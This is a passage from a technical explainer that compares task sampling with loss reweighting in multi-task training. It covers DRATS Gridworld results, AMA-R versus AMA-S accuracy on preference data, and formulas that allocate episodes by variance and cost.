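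Reweighting avoids this problem because every task appears in every batch. A sampler can compensate by periodically testing the neglected tasks, but that takes time. Zang and colleagues report that their earlier method, which re-evaluates old samples, has a dynamic-regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ sources and $T$ steps, compared with $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for DUCB-OGD. With four sources and 10,000 steps, the bounds are 200 and about 1,414, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But Zang and colleagues estimate that re-evaluation adds 0.36 seconds per step for each unit of stored data to the 21 seconds for training, so a step would take 57 seconds with a buffer size of 100.

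### The Gridworld comparison

Corrado and colleagues directly compared sampling and reweighting in the four-task Gridworld, whose goals are increasingly distant. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.001 for every other step, and episodes last at most 15 steps. One version of DRATS sampled tasks from $q$, while the other sampled them equally and multiplied their returns by $q_i$.

Over 50 runs, the reweighted version learned much more slowly than the sampling version, and also more slowly than ordinary training with equal sampling and no weights. Corrado and colleagues argue that this is because reweighting reduces the influence of the easy tasks, so the policy solves them later and has less to transfer to the hard ones. The reweighted version also keeps collecting just as many episodes on the easy tasks after solving them.

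They also measured how many episodes each task needs for an accurate gradient. They used the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To reach a similarity of 0.2 on every task, the four tasks needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. If the easiest task needed 1,000 episodes, this allocation would require 8,500 in total. Equal collection would require 16,000, because every task would get as many episodes as the hardest one.

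A similarity of 0.2 means the two gradients are about 78 degrees apart, so even the better allocation gives only a rough direction. The amount of data each task needs probably also changes as the policy improves. DRATS bases its probabilities on return gaps rather than on these measurements, so it favours tasks that need more data without matching the ratio exactly.

The size of the weights may explain part of the result. The weights must be $kq_i$ for the batch average to match the sampling version's expected gradient, but only $q_i$ appears in the description of the test. If the experiment used $q_i$, the gradients were a quarter of the correct size. With plain gradient steps, this alone could make reweighting slower than ordinary training. An optimizer such as Adam would cancel most of the difference.

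This is the only direct comparison of the two methods in the DRATS experiments, so the evidence that sampling works better than reweighting comes from a small problem with sparse rewards and doesn't cover the simulated robots.

### AMA-R against AMA-S

AutoMixAlign compares a reweighting version, AMA-R, with a sampling version, AMA-S, on language models. Both draw from fixed preference datasets. In the original experiments, AMA-R had the higher average score on two of the three mixtures. On the mixture of all three tasks, AMA-R led by 4.8 points on IFEval and 4.7 on AlpacaEval, while AMA-S led by 3.9 on Toxigen and 1.4 on MBPP.

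With only two or three tasks, equal sampling still gives the hardest one half or a third of the data, so reweighting wastes relatively little. Corrado and colleagues therefore built a harder case with eleven tasks. One had 10,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the other ten each had a copy of the same 250 coding comparisons.

AMA-R samples every task equally, so in one pass of 12,500 examples it trains on only about 1,136 harmlessness comparisons but repeats each of the 250 coding comparisons about 45 times. Its rate of non-toxic answers peaked at 90%, while AMA-S quickly approached 100% as it sampled more of the harmlessness data. The artificial mixture shows how reweighting can fail when many tasks are redundant, but not how often this happens in practice.

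Zang and colleagues also ran both versions on their mixture of DPO data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Worst source: AMA-R | Worst source: AMA-S | Average: AMA-R | Average: AMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.19 | 80.25 | 79.45 | 82.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.22 | 77.37 | 78.00 | 80.48 |

AMA-S did better than AMA-R by 2 to 3 points on every measure. AMA-R's average accuracy was also lower than with equal sampling and no weights, by 1.1 points on the Qwen model and 3.1 on the Llama model. The two versions took almost the same time per step, 21.5 seconds for AMA-R and 21.7 for AMA-S.

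Zang and colleagues do not report how much AMA-R or AMA-S varies between runs. For equal sampling on the Qwen model, worst-source accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.65 points over three runs. If both methods vary as much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The 2.06-point gap on that model could then easily be chance, though AMA-S did better on both models.

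Neither set of results isolates the effect of sampling, because AMA-S's update also concentrates the weights less than AMA-R's does. Neither study ran the cleaner test of giving both versions the same sequence of weights.

### When to weight the loss instead

Reweighting is the natural choice when the training data cannot be controlled. An online service receives whatever requests its users make, and a company may already have paid for a fixed set of annotations. If a group has only a few hundred examples, sampling from it more often mostly repeats the same examples, while weighting can keep using every example at its normal frequency. Results from An and colleagues suggest trying lower learning rates in such cases, especially when some weights are large.

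Weighting the loss also works well when the weights are close to equal or when the noise is mainly in the low-weight tasks, as in the example with variances of 10, 10, 10 and 0.1. It is easier to use when weights change faster than new data can arrive, for example when one batch of robot episodes takes hours to collect.

Differences in cost are another reason to use weights. If an episode of task $i$ costs $c_i$ and the total budget is fixed, the same calculation as before gives

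$$n_i \propto \frac{q_i\sqrt{s_i}}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

Suppose the four tasks have equal variances, but an episode of the fourth takes nine times the resources to collect as an episode of any other. The fourth task's best share of the episodes is then 44% instead of 70%. Weights of 1.6 on its episodes and 0.53 on the others restore the intended objective. This calculation accounts only for noise, so a task with very rare successes may still need more episodes.

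If the variances are unknown, a learner can collect half of its data equally across tasks and half in proportion to $q$, then weight each episode by $q_i/p_i$. In the four-task example, the hard task gets 47.5% of the episodes and each of the others gets 17.5%. The variance is 0.0120 when the tasks are equally noisy, close to the best possible 0.0100. In the uneven case, it is 0.0182, compared with 0.0307 for sampling from $q$ alone. No episode has a weight above 2, because each task's share $p_i$ is at least half of $q_i$. Every task also gets at least an eighth of the data.
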